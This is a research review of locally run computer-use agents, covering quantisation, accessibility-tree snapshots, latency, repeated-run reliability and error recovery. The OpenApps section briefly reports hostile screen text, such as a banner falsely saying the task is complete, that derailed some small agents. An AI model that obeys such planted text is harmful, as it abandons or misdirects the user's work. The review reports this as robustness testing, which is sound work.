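Most people who run a 27B model at home run a quantised version. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models on three standard tests. In a 4-bit format that newer Nvidia cards handle natively, Qwen3-8B lost 2.2 points on general knowledge, 1.9 on mathematical word problems and 2.0 on common sense. Gemma3-12B lost 4.1, 3.6 and 2.1. In another 4-bit format, which compresses only the weights, Gemma3-12B lost 3.0, 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the choice of format can matter as much as the number of bits.

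Ozaki found no benefit from higher precision in one family, Qwen3.6-35B. The model found one fewer of the 40 violations at 8 bits than at 4, and seven fewer at 16 bits than at 8. Higher precision would not normally make a model worse, so these differences probably reflect chance or the particular manuscript. The results still suggest that 4 bits is a reasonable choice when memory is limited.

All of these tests ask for a single answer, but an agent makes a long series of decisions, and a small loss on each can add up. In a hypothetical case where quantisation lowered the chance of a correct step from 99% to 97%, the chance of 25 correct steps in a row would fall from 78% to 47%. An agent can recover from some wrong steps, so a two-point loss on a question set could be harmless or serious when the model runs as an agent.

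In the data-engineering study, 4-bit quantised models were able to carry out several steps in a row, but the study didn't compare them with unquantised versions. Running the same text-reading agent at 4 and 16 bits on long desktop tasks would show whether quantisation makes it less reliable, but none of these studies did that.

### Building and reading the tree

Capturing the screen as text takes time before the model starts processing it. *OSWorld-Human* timed an agent running on GPT-4.1, a cloud model, on one task in each of nine Linux programs, first with screenshots alone and then with the accessibility tree added. Building the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the window contained, including hidden ones. LibreOffice, whose trees can contain thousands of elements, was among the slowest. The tree also added thousands of tokens to every prompt.

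Adding the tree also cut the agent's steps in GIMP from 49 to 17, but raised them from 14 to 50, the limit, in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and from 21 to 50 in its word processor. When the screenshot also had numbered marks, the spreadsheet task took only 10 steps and the word processor task 16. One task per program is too few to show which programs suit the tree, but a large tree can clearly slow an agent down as well as help it.

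A language model handles a prompt in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, processing many tokens together, and in decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill is much faster per token, but an agent reads thousands of tokens to write a short command. *OSWorld-Human* found that model calls for planning and for reviewing the last action took 76% to 96% of the total time, and that prefill took up most of the time in those calls. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones because the harness kept adding the full history to the prompt.

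### Why the model has to read the snapshot again

While reading, the model computes intermediate results for each token. The software can keep these in memory and skip the reading if the same text comes up again, a technique called prompt caching. With a prompt it had already processed, Ozaki's software reported an apparent speed of 518,067 tokens per second, hundreds of times its real reading speed.

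However, the results for each token depend on all the text before it, so the software can reuse them only up to the first difference between the old prompt and the new one. In the Preferences dialog, checking the box changed the fourth of the seven lines. The software could reuse the results for the first three lines and the beginning of the fourth, but it would have to process everything after that again, including the unchanged Cancel button.

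Usually the model can't reuse even that much. Vardanyan's harness puts the snapshot after the notes on earlier steps. Each step adds a note, which changes the text before the snapshot, so the model has to read the whole snapshot again even if nothing on the screen has changed. If the snapshot came before the notes, the model could reuse the part before the first changed element. But his versioned references would prevent that too, because the version number on every line changes with each new snapshot.

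A harness can record earlier snapshots as lists of changes. *Read More, Think More* did this for the previous nine steps, which reduced the average prompt from 39,011 tokens with full snapshots to 13,670. The shorter history worked just as well for gpt-oss-20b, which completed 49.1% of the tasks with the changes, 48.8% with the full snapshots and 46.4% with no history. This leaves more room in the context window, but the model still has to read the current snapshot at every step.

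### A 25-step task at a measured speed

Suppose each snapshot has 8,000 tokens and the task takes 25 steps. Ozaki measured speeds for a realistic case, a 17-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B on a DGX Spark, a compact Nvidia desktop workstation. The model read 13,029 tokens in 16.9 seconds, or 771 per second, and wrote about 33 tokens per second. The table adds the shortest time that *OSWorld-Human* reports for building a tree.

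| Part of the step | One step | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tree | 3.0 s | 75 s |
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 10.4 s | 259 s |
| Writing a command of 50 tokens | 1.5 s | 38 s |
| **Total without reasoning** | **14.9 s** | **372 s** |
| Writing 500 tokens of reasoning first | 15.1 s | 378 s |
| **Total with reasoning** | **30.0 s** | **750 s** |

The task takes a little over six minutes without reasoning and twelve and a half minutes with it. These figures come from different machines and leave out the program's response time, so they show only the rough scale. Even a modest amount of reasoning takes longer than reading the snapshot. With a model like gpt-oss-20b, which completed fewer than half as many WorkArena tasks at low reasoning effort, the user has to choose between a faster agent and a more reliable one.

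How long a local model takes to start answering depends heavily on the graphics card. Knoop and Holtmann measured this delay for Qwen3-8B on three consumer cards, using a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. It was 9.7 seconds on an RTX 5060 Ti, which they price at $500, 5.2 seconds on a $900 RTX 5070 Ti, and 0.45 seconds on a $2,000 RTX 5090. The cards were handling eight requests at once, so a single user would wait less. With the most expensive card and an 8B model, the time spent reading the snapshot is hardly a problem, but a model of that size is weaker than larger ones.

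Local models may also run more slowly at home than in published tests. Wei and colleagues ran Qwen-3.5-27B on two H100 data-centre GPUs, and it still took 57.3 seconds per step. At an average of 33 steps, that is about half an hour per task, compared with about five minutes for GPT-5.4. Few people could therefore reproduce Qwen's 32.3% score at home in a reasonable time.

### When memory runs out

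The model's weights and the intermediate results for the prompt both have to fit in memory, and how much room those results need depends on the model's design. When Ozaki raised the context length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, one 17-gigabyte model needed about 1 gigabyte more memory, while a 67-gigabyte model needed about 50 gigabytes more. A user therefore can't tell from the download size whether an agent with long snapshots will fit.

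Small devices limit the choice of model. Prieto and Abad (2025), in *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models*, found that models with 7 billion or more weights didn't fit at 16 bits on a board with 8 gigabytes of memory, and a 14-billion-weight model didn't fit even after quantisation. An ordinary desktop processor had enough memory for these models but generated text at only about half the speed of the board's graphics chip.

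If memory fills up, the operating system starts moving data to disk, and the model becomes very slow. The harness may then time out on a reply that would have been correct. According to the database study, this problem, like a context length set without a limit, produces results that look exactly like a failure of the model, and may have affected published tests of local models. A user whose agent suddenly becomes unreliable should check memory use before changing the model.

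### What a shorter snapshot leaves out

Shortening the snapshot is the most direct way to save time. At 771 tokens per second, cutting it from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 would save about nine seconds per step. The simplest method is to set a fixed limit, such as the 10,000 tokens in *OSWorld-Human*, but the model then receives nothing past that limit. In a spreadsheet, the cells could take up all of those tokens, and a dialog that had just opened would be left out.

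A shorter format can also lose information without dropping any controls. The accessibility tree in *Read More, Think More* used about an eighth as many tokens as the HTML, partly because it left out layout details such as which element lies on top of another. Agents given the HTML had fewer clicks intercepted by a different element. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained most from the HTML on filtering lists, completing about 39 more of the 60 tasks than with the tree.

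With the extra text in the HTML, gpt-oss-20b completed about 37 fewer of the 90 tasks that involved ordering from a catalogue. Reading the HTML would also take 73 seconds per step on Ozaki's workstation, compared with about 9 for the tree. A local agent therefore has good reason to use the shorter text, but it will then be unable to do some tasks that a cloud model can do with the full page. This is one argument for handing the hardest steps to a cloud model.

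## Why does an agent that succeeded once fail the next time?

Someone who wants an agent to file the same report every Friday needs it to succeed every time. A better model or a faster computer can raise an agent's average score, but the average doesn't show whether the agent succeeds at the same tasks in each run. In the component tests of Guan and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 mini got the same score in two runs, but more than one task in six had a different outcome.

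### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run has the same chance p of success and the runs don't affect each other, then:

```
Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
Pass^k = p^k
```

For a set of tasks, researchers calculate the value for each task and take the average. Here are two invented agents with the same average success:

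| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on task 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of success on task 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |

Agent A is more useful, even though Agent B has the better Pass@3, because a user can learn to give Agent A only the first task but can't rely on Agent B for either one.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the work that introduced Pass^k, give these formulas for a task with c successes in n runs:

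```
Pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
Pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of Pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. The estimate of Pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must therefore include a success.

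Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can test several programs and throw away the bad ones. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that Pass@k is the wrong measure for computer-use agents because every run changes something. An agent that sends two wrong emails and then the right one would get full credit under Pass@3.

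Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on customer-service tasks that involved calling database functions, without a screen. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that these tasks took only minutes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but only about 25% of them in all eight runs. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them in all eight runs. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

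### How small errors multiply

As the example of the quantised model showed, a small loss at each step adds up over a long task. For a task with 20 steps, each with the same chance of being correct independently of the others, the chances are:

| Chance that one step is correct | One perfect run | Three perfect runs in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |

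An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would usually fail this task. To complete 95% of runs without an error, it would have to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

This calculation is rough because steps aren't equally hard. If a run has 19 easy clicks and one difficult date picker, its result depends almost entirely on the date picker. An agent can also recover from some wrong steps, so the calculation underestimates how often it succeeds.

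Earlier steps also affect later ones. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in business software, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on the same workflow for handling an employee's grievance, with very different results. In one run the agent finished the part in ERPNext, a business-management system, and then stalled. *SaaS-Bench* traces such differences to a few decisions, such as which program to open first, how to read an ambiguous field, and whether to retry after a failure. A different choice leads to different screens, and so to different later mistakes. Other failures are consistent. A model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense-claim task.

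### Ten runs of the same tasks

The most detailed study of this problem, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026), tested agents that work from screenshots by running them repeatedly on *OSWorld*'s Linux tasks. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the remaining 42% or so, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A developer could record a successful demonstration of any of these tasks, and a user who tried the same task might see it fail.

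In most experiments, the researchers ran each task three times. Smaller models succeeded less often and repeated a smaller share of their successes. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs, was 87% of the average success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5, but 67% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 60% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 55% for OpenCUA, another open model trained for computer use. The researchers then tested three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans.

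### Randomness in the model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

An agent that succeeds once often succeeds again, but not always. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model, with the same set-up and at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. With a second model, 12.7% of 820 tasks did so.

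One reason is the hardware, according to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents. A server handles many requests together, and how it groups them can slightly change the rounding in its calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can decide which one the model writes. A personal computer that handles one request at a time should avoid much of this variation.

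Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of randomness by setting the temperature to zero and using a method of calculation that gives the same result however the server groups requests. In a further test, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the harness gave it the same plan in every run. These are the results for the smaller models:

| Model and setting | Average success (Pass^1) | Pass^3 |
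|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, normal | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fixed decoding | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fixed decoding and plan | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA, normal | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenCUA, fixed decoding | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| OpenCUA, fixed decoding and plan | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, normal | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fixed decoding | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, fixed decoding and plan | 26.4% | 16.9% |

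Fixed decoding helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen, which reliably completed 20 fewer tasks. One explanation is that the agent now always picks the most likely action, so a task that used to work half the time will always work if that action is right and always fail if it is wrong. The researchers also suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well when something on the screen changes.

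An agent that did the same thing every time would have the same Pass^1 and Pass^3. Even with fixed decoding, Qwen's Pass^1 was 29.3% and its Pass^3 was 16.6%, so something outside the model presumably differed between runs.

D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script that replays the clicks and key presses from a successful run without looking at the screen. On *OSWorld*, where every task starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the 70.6% of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose runs it copied. On the researchers' own set of phone tasks, where the data, themes and starting screens vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A recorded sequence can therefore work well when the computer always starts in the same state, but it rarely works when conditions change.

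### Unclear instructions

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time because it interprets an ambiguous instruction differently. For the *OSWorld* task "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default style of the open document. That is a reasonable reading, but the checking program tested whether the default had changed for all new documents. Another task is to add a "note" to a slide, which could mean a comment, a text box or speaker notes.

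Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include whatever the checking program required, such as an exact file name. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries after a failure. The agent learned either only that it had failed, or also what was wrong, from a language model that played the user and knew the requirements. These are the Pass^3 results:

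| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

With clarified instructions, GPT-5 succeeded three times in a row on as many tasks as it had completed in an average single run with the original instructions. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with repeated attempts at an unclear one. Kimi improved a great deal with feedback but only a little with clearer instructions.

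These gains probably overstate what a user could achieve by writing more carefully, because some of the unclear instructions were really faults in the tests. In one task, the user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the checking program mistakenly accepted only three. Agents that did as the user asked always failed, and they always passed once the rewritten instruction asked for three. In another, the user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, but the program checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The rewriting also introduced mistakes, and people had to correct 25 of the 361 instructions, mostly because they had become impossible to carry out.

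A real user could run into a case like the Times New Roman one, and the agent can't work out which default that user had in mind, however much computing power it has. The researchers didn't test clarification with the small models. A small model might benefit less from clarification, since it still has to carry out the clearer instruction.

### Plans that change from run to run

Even with a clear instruction, an agent can choose different routes to a goal in different runs. It might change a setting through a menu in one run and with a terminal command in the next, and one route may be easier to get wrong.

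To test this, the researchers ran each task several times with the clarified instructions. A language model compared the successful and failed runs, then wrote a step-by-step plan and advice on what to do and avoid. The researchers gave the agent this text for its next runs and repeated the process once to refine the text.

GPT-5's Pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% with the first plans and to 65.1% with the refined ones. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers think the plans hurt Claude because it often works by writing code, which can change a file without visible effect. The model that compared the runs couldn't detect those changes, so its advice was incomplete.

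The GPT-5 result is good evidence that differences in the plan between runs cause some failures. Plans drawn from past runs helped GPT-5. Plans written before any attempt had given the smaller models little or no benefit beyond that of fixed decoding, except that they undid the harm to Qwen. However, the researchers told the model that compared the runs which ones had succeeded, and a harness on a user's computer would usually have to determine that without being told.

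### Why two identical starts diverge

Test environments reset the computer before each run, but the starting screen can still vary. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared clean resets of the same Linux desktop one minute apart. The clock had changed, and notifications, system tray icons, web content and the exact way the screen is drawn can also differ.

More differences appear during a run. A page may load more slowly, an unrelated dialog may open, or a different window may have the keyboard focus. Text from an earlier step may still be selected in a text field, so the same key press could replace that text instead of adding to it. The model chooses its next action from the changed screen, so a small difference can lead to a different action, which changes the screen further. Two runs had the same first four steps but differed at the fifth, and one succeeded while the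 other failed.

Timing varies even when an agent's behaviour hardly changes. In Guan and colleagues' repeated component tests, the average number of actions on successful tasks changed by at most 0.4, while the average duration changed by up to 11 seconds.

Yang and colleagues ran six models three times on 361 tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. They counted a task as flipped if it scored zero in at least one run and above zero in another. All the agents saw screenshots.

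| Model | Average score | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (cloud) | 66.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 (cloud) | 55.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6% | 20.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 37.7% | 15.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 16.6% |

OpenCUA-32B switched between success and failure least often, but mainly because it failed most tasks every time. A fairer measure is the share of tasks a model completed at least once that it also failed at least once. Roughly calculated from the table, this share is about one in six for Gemini, one in three for OpenCUA-32B, and more than two in five for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models small enough to run locally are again the least consistent.

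Yang and colleagues also used the flips to improve the harness. Their software compares the successful and failed runs of each task, looks for faults that several tasks share, and edits the harness's code. With the edited harness, Qwen3-VL-32B's average rose from 38.6% to 50.9% without any change to the model. When the software had only one run of each task, the average reached 43.1%. These averages don't show whether the outcomes flipped less often afterwards.

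Cosmetic changes can also make an agent less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, time zone and position of the dock (the bar of program icons). Claude's Pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% and GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, though GPT-5's drop could be due to chance. Kimi's score barely changed.

### Different themes, languages and content

Programs on a user's computer change more than those on a test computer, which is repeatedly reset. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple web apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content researchers can change. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. Most agents received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B received only the screenshot.

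The best-known result is for Kimi-VL, a small open model whose success rate ranged from 63% in one version of the apps to 4% in another, excluding tasks it never completed in any version. Across all 15 tasks, its success rate was 21% in the standard version and ranged from 29% with a black-and-white theme to 2% when the apps were in German or contained hostile text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, success varied more than twice as much across versions as it did between runs in the same version. A test that uses only one version would miss most of that variation.

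UI-TARS completed 41% of the tasks in the standard version of the apps and 5% with a dark theme. It also looped 2.2 times per run with the dark theme, compared with 1.2 in the standard version. Other models were more affected by the apps' content. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to its task in 3% of standard runs, but in 40% to 45% of runs when the apps contained long descriptions or hostile text.

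The larger cloud models were steadier on average. GPT-4o's success rate stayed between 78% and 84% in all eight versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's between 69% and 82%. Claude's success rate at forwarding a message still ranged from 20% to 100%, though each task was run too few times to measure such differences precisely. D'Oro and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. On their phone tasks, changing one factor, such as the stored data, the theme or the starting screen, shifted success rates by an average of 9 to 21 points.

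### What a text snapshot removes

Reading the screen as text removes some of these causes, but most of them remain.

| Cause | Effect of using a text snapshot |
|---|---|
| Wallpaper, colours, fonts, cursor size | Removed, because the tree doesn't describe them to the model |
| Icon style and position of controls | Mostly removed if the agent acts by element reference |
| Clock and notifications | Removed only if the harness leaves them out |
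| Keyboard focus | Remains when the agent types, but not when it calls an element's own action |
| Loading times | Remain, and can still make a reference stale |
| Language and content of the program | Remain |
| Randomness in the model | Remains |
| Unclear instructions | Remain |
| Changing plans | Remain |

Ullrich and colleagues' extra tests give some support for the first row. With a screenshot and the tree, GPT-4o added items to a to-do list every time in ten versions with different fonts, colours and languages, but it failed in every version without the tree. UI-TARS, which saw only screenshots, succeeded every time in nine versions but only a third of the time when the font was Roboto.

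Adding an item to a list is very easy, though. On tasks with several steps across the calendar, messenger and to-do list, GPT-4o with the tree got at least one step right 67% of the time but received only 22% of the credit. Kimi-VL also had the tree when its success rate collapsed in German, so a small model with the tree can still fail when the text itself changes.

Neither Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a text-only agent, so their figures can't show how much steadier one would be. It would still meet small differences between runs. In this invented example, the same window looks like this on Monday:

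```
- window "Documents" [ref=e1]:
  - button "New folder" [ref=e2]
  - button "Share" [ref=e3]
```

On Tuesday, a status message has appeared:

```
- window "Documents" [ref=e1]:
  - status "Last backup: 10:42" [ref=e2]
  - button "New folder" [ref=e3]
  - button "Share" [ref=e4]
```

The new line has changed the reference of every element below it, so a recorded click on e2 would no longer create a folder. A model that reads the new snapshot can choose e3, but its prompt differs from Monday's, so even fixed decoding no longer guarantees the same answer. The harness could make the two snapshots more alike by leaving out status messages, but that would hide messages such as "Backup failed".

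## Why do agents fail to notice and undo their mistakes?

An agent may still complete a task after a wrong step, but it has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and restore the earlier state. It also has to know when the task is finished, or it will stop too early or keep changing work that was already correct. An agent can be good at one of these things and bad at another, and a text snapshot of the screen helps with some more than others.

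### A mistake that disappears from the snapshot

Take the Preferences dialog again, where the user wants the word processor to save automatically every 5 minutes. This time the dialog opens on its General tab, which has a checked box called "Keep backup copies". The agent assumes the box is part of the job and clicks it, which turns backups off. It then opens the Saving tab, checks the right box and enters "5". The snapshot now looks like this:

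```
- dialog "Preferences" [ref=e1]:
  - tab "General" [ref=e2]
  - tab "Saving" [selected] [ref=e3]
  - checkbox "Save automatically" [checked] [ref=e4]
  - spinbutton "Minutes between saves" [ref=e5]: "5"
  - button "Apply" [ref=e6]
  - button "Cancel" [ref=e7]
```

Every line is the same as it would be without the mistake. The agent clicks Apply, both changes take effect, and the user may not discover the missing backups until they need one.

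The agent's one good chance to notice its mistake was in the snapshot right after the wrong click, where the line for the backup box no longer had the word "checked". Once the agent switched tabs, the box was no longer in the snapshot. This kind of change is easy to spot in text because the harness can compare two snapshots line by line and point out the difference.

An agent needs a history to find the cause of a mistake, because a snapshot shows only the current state of a window, not how it got that way. In a harness like Vardanyan's, that history is the model's own notes. If the note for the mistaken step wrongly reads "turned on backups", the agent has no correct record of what it did.

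Before the agent clicks Apply, it could click Cancel, but this would discard the correct changes along with the mistake. After clicking Apply, it would have to return to the General tab, check the box and apply again. It could do this only if it knew that the box had been checked before. The harness could look this up if it had saved the old snapshots to disk.

The snapshot after Apply is also weak evidence that the task is finished, because the disabled button doesn't show whether the agent made the right changes.

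### Taking over after a mistake

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice and recover from mistakes, using a benchmark called GUI-RobustEval. The benchmark draws on about 1,500 failed *OSWorld* runs by 12 agents. Experts found the step where each run went wrong, sorted the mistakes into 11 types, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step. The test software replays the run up to the mistake, adds 0, 1, 3 or 5 of the steps that followed it, then gives the agent under test the history and lets it continue. The benchmark has 1,216 cases.

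The table shows how often the agents, which all saw screenshots, went on to complete the task. The last column shows how often the agent, in its first response after taking over, recognised the error.

| Model | 0 steps after | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (cloud) | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
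| GPT-5.1 (cloud) | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | – |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded about half as often five steps after the mistake as it did immediately after the mistake. Bu and colleagues suggest that by then the computer is further from the goal and the history of wrong steps misleads the model. In one place, they also describe the first column as containing only correct steps. If so, the drop from the first column to the second includes the effect of the mistake itself.

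The two GPT-5.1 rows show that noticing an error isn't enough. GPT-5.1 noticed about a third of the errors in both set-ups, but it completed more than twice as many tasks when Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find things on the screen, did the aiming. An agent that acts by element reference doesn't have to aim, so it may also be better at carrying out a repair once it knows what to do.

Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but their results don't fully support this. GUI-Owl-7B recognised 5.9% of the errors, yet it completed more than a quarter of the tasks when it took over right after the mistake. It may have noticed some errors a step or two later, which the measure doesn't count. And after a click that hit nothing, an agent can recover by clicking again, without recognising the error.

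The agents were also mostly continuing another agent's run, with its history converted into their own format. They might handle their own mistakes better or worse.

### Why a wrong plan is harder to repair than a misplaced click

Success after a mistake depended heavily on its type. Some mistakes had more than one cause, so the counts overlap.

| Type of mistake | Count | Average success afterwards |
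|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Inaccurate click or drag | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped a necessary step, such as Save | 67 | 28.6% |
| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Didn't know how to reach the goal | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 23 | 16.7% |
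| Wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Didn't realise the task was done or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |

When a click misses, the next screen usually shows it. If the agent expected a menu to open and none did, it can click again from almost the same state. A wrong plan is harder to notice because every action can work exactly as the agent intended. If the agent formats the wrong column, the next screen shows a formatted column, as it expected. The agent also checks the result with the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

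In one case, the agent had to record processor statistics in a file on the desktop. It typed a command that gave the file the right name but no location, perhaps because it assumed the terminal was already in the desktop folder. The file went to the user's home folder instead. Nothing looked wrong, so the agent would have had to check the desktop to notice the mistake.

The accessibility tree should help most with the mistakes in the upper rows, such as inaccurate clicks and actions with no effect, but agents already recovered from those relatively often. A text-reading agent will therefore make fewer of the mistakes that are easier to recover from, while the harder ones remain.

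### What training on recovery gained

Bu and colleagues think agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes partly because of their training data. Human demonstrations contain human mistakes, and most mistakes in existing training data are obvious at once, whereas an agent's own mistakes may surface only several steps later.

The RoTS method has three agents attempt 20,000 tasks and stores the runs as branches of a tree. In successful runs, it returns to steps where the agent often chooses badly and retries them to find new mistakes. In failed runs, it returns to the point of error and has an agent continue with advice from neighbouring runs, which produces examples of recovery.

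To see what these examples contribute, the researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four sets of 100,000 examples:

| Training data | Errors noticed | Success after an error | *OSWorld* average | *OSWorld* Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% demonstrations, 10% human corrections | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% demonstrations, 10% agent recoveries | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
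| All from agents' runs | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing the human corrections with agent recoveries changed only a tenth of the data, but success after an error rose from 11.5% to 19.5%. This is good evidence that a model learns recovery best from the kinds of mistakes agents make. Some of the gain could come from the quality of the runs, since one of the three agents was the larger Qwen3-VL-Plus.

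When recovery data made up 30% of the training examples, the *OSWorld* average fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery data. The trained models sometimes wasted steps reconsidering work that was already correct.

Trained on 800,000 examples, RoTS-7B averaged 36.3% on OSWorld-Verified, with a Pass^4 of 26.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer general model of similar size, scored 33.9% and 21.6%. On GUI-RobustEval, when the models took over a task five steps after a mistake, RoTS-7B completed 26.7% of tasks and Qwen3-VL-8B completed 25.0%. The special training therefore made RoTS-7B more consistent than a newer general model, but only slightly better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers all work at Alibaba, which makes both models. RoTS-7B learned from screenshots, so an agent that reads screen text would need its own training data.

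### Why a matching screen isn't enough

The simplest way to check whether an agent has undone a mistake is to compare the screen with how it looked before. But Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen and the snapshot stay identical, so their test also examines what happens next.

To test recovery, researchers replay the actions of a successful run three times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds. They then stop the run at some step and have a model deliberately do something wrong. The agent under test gets a limited number of steps to return to the state before the error. The recovery counts as a success if the screen matches the earlier one almost exactly and replaying the rest of the original actions still completes the task.

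The two checks catch different failures. When only one passed, the combined test counted the recovery as failed, and human judges agreed in 81.2% of cases. The judges sometimes disagreed with each other, so even people find it hard to tell whether a state has been restored.

The replay can still miss damage unrelated to the task. In the Preferences example, an agent that returned to the Saving tab with backups still off would pass both checks, because the screen would match and the remaining actions would set automatic saving correctly.

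### With and without an instruction to go back

In the first version of the test, the agent received no instruction to recover and simply continued with its task. These are the shares of cases on *OSWorld* in which it restored the earlier state, depending on how many steps it had:

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (cloud) | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
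| GPT-5.4 (cloud) | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to restore an earlier state on their own. The model's written reasoning supports this, since it seldom resembled a plan to go back. But the low figures for longer attempts may understate how often agents can repair the error. An agent that undid its mistake in one step and then carried on would have moved past the earlier state by the tenth step, and the test would count that as a failure.

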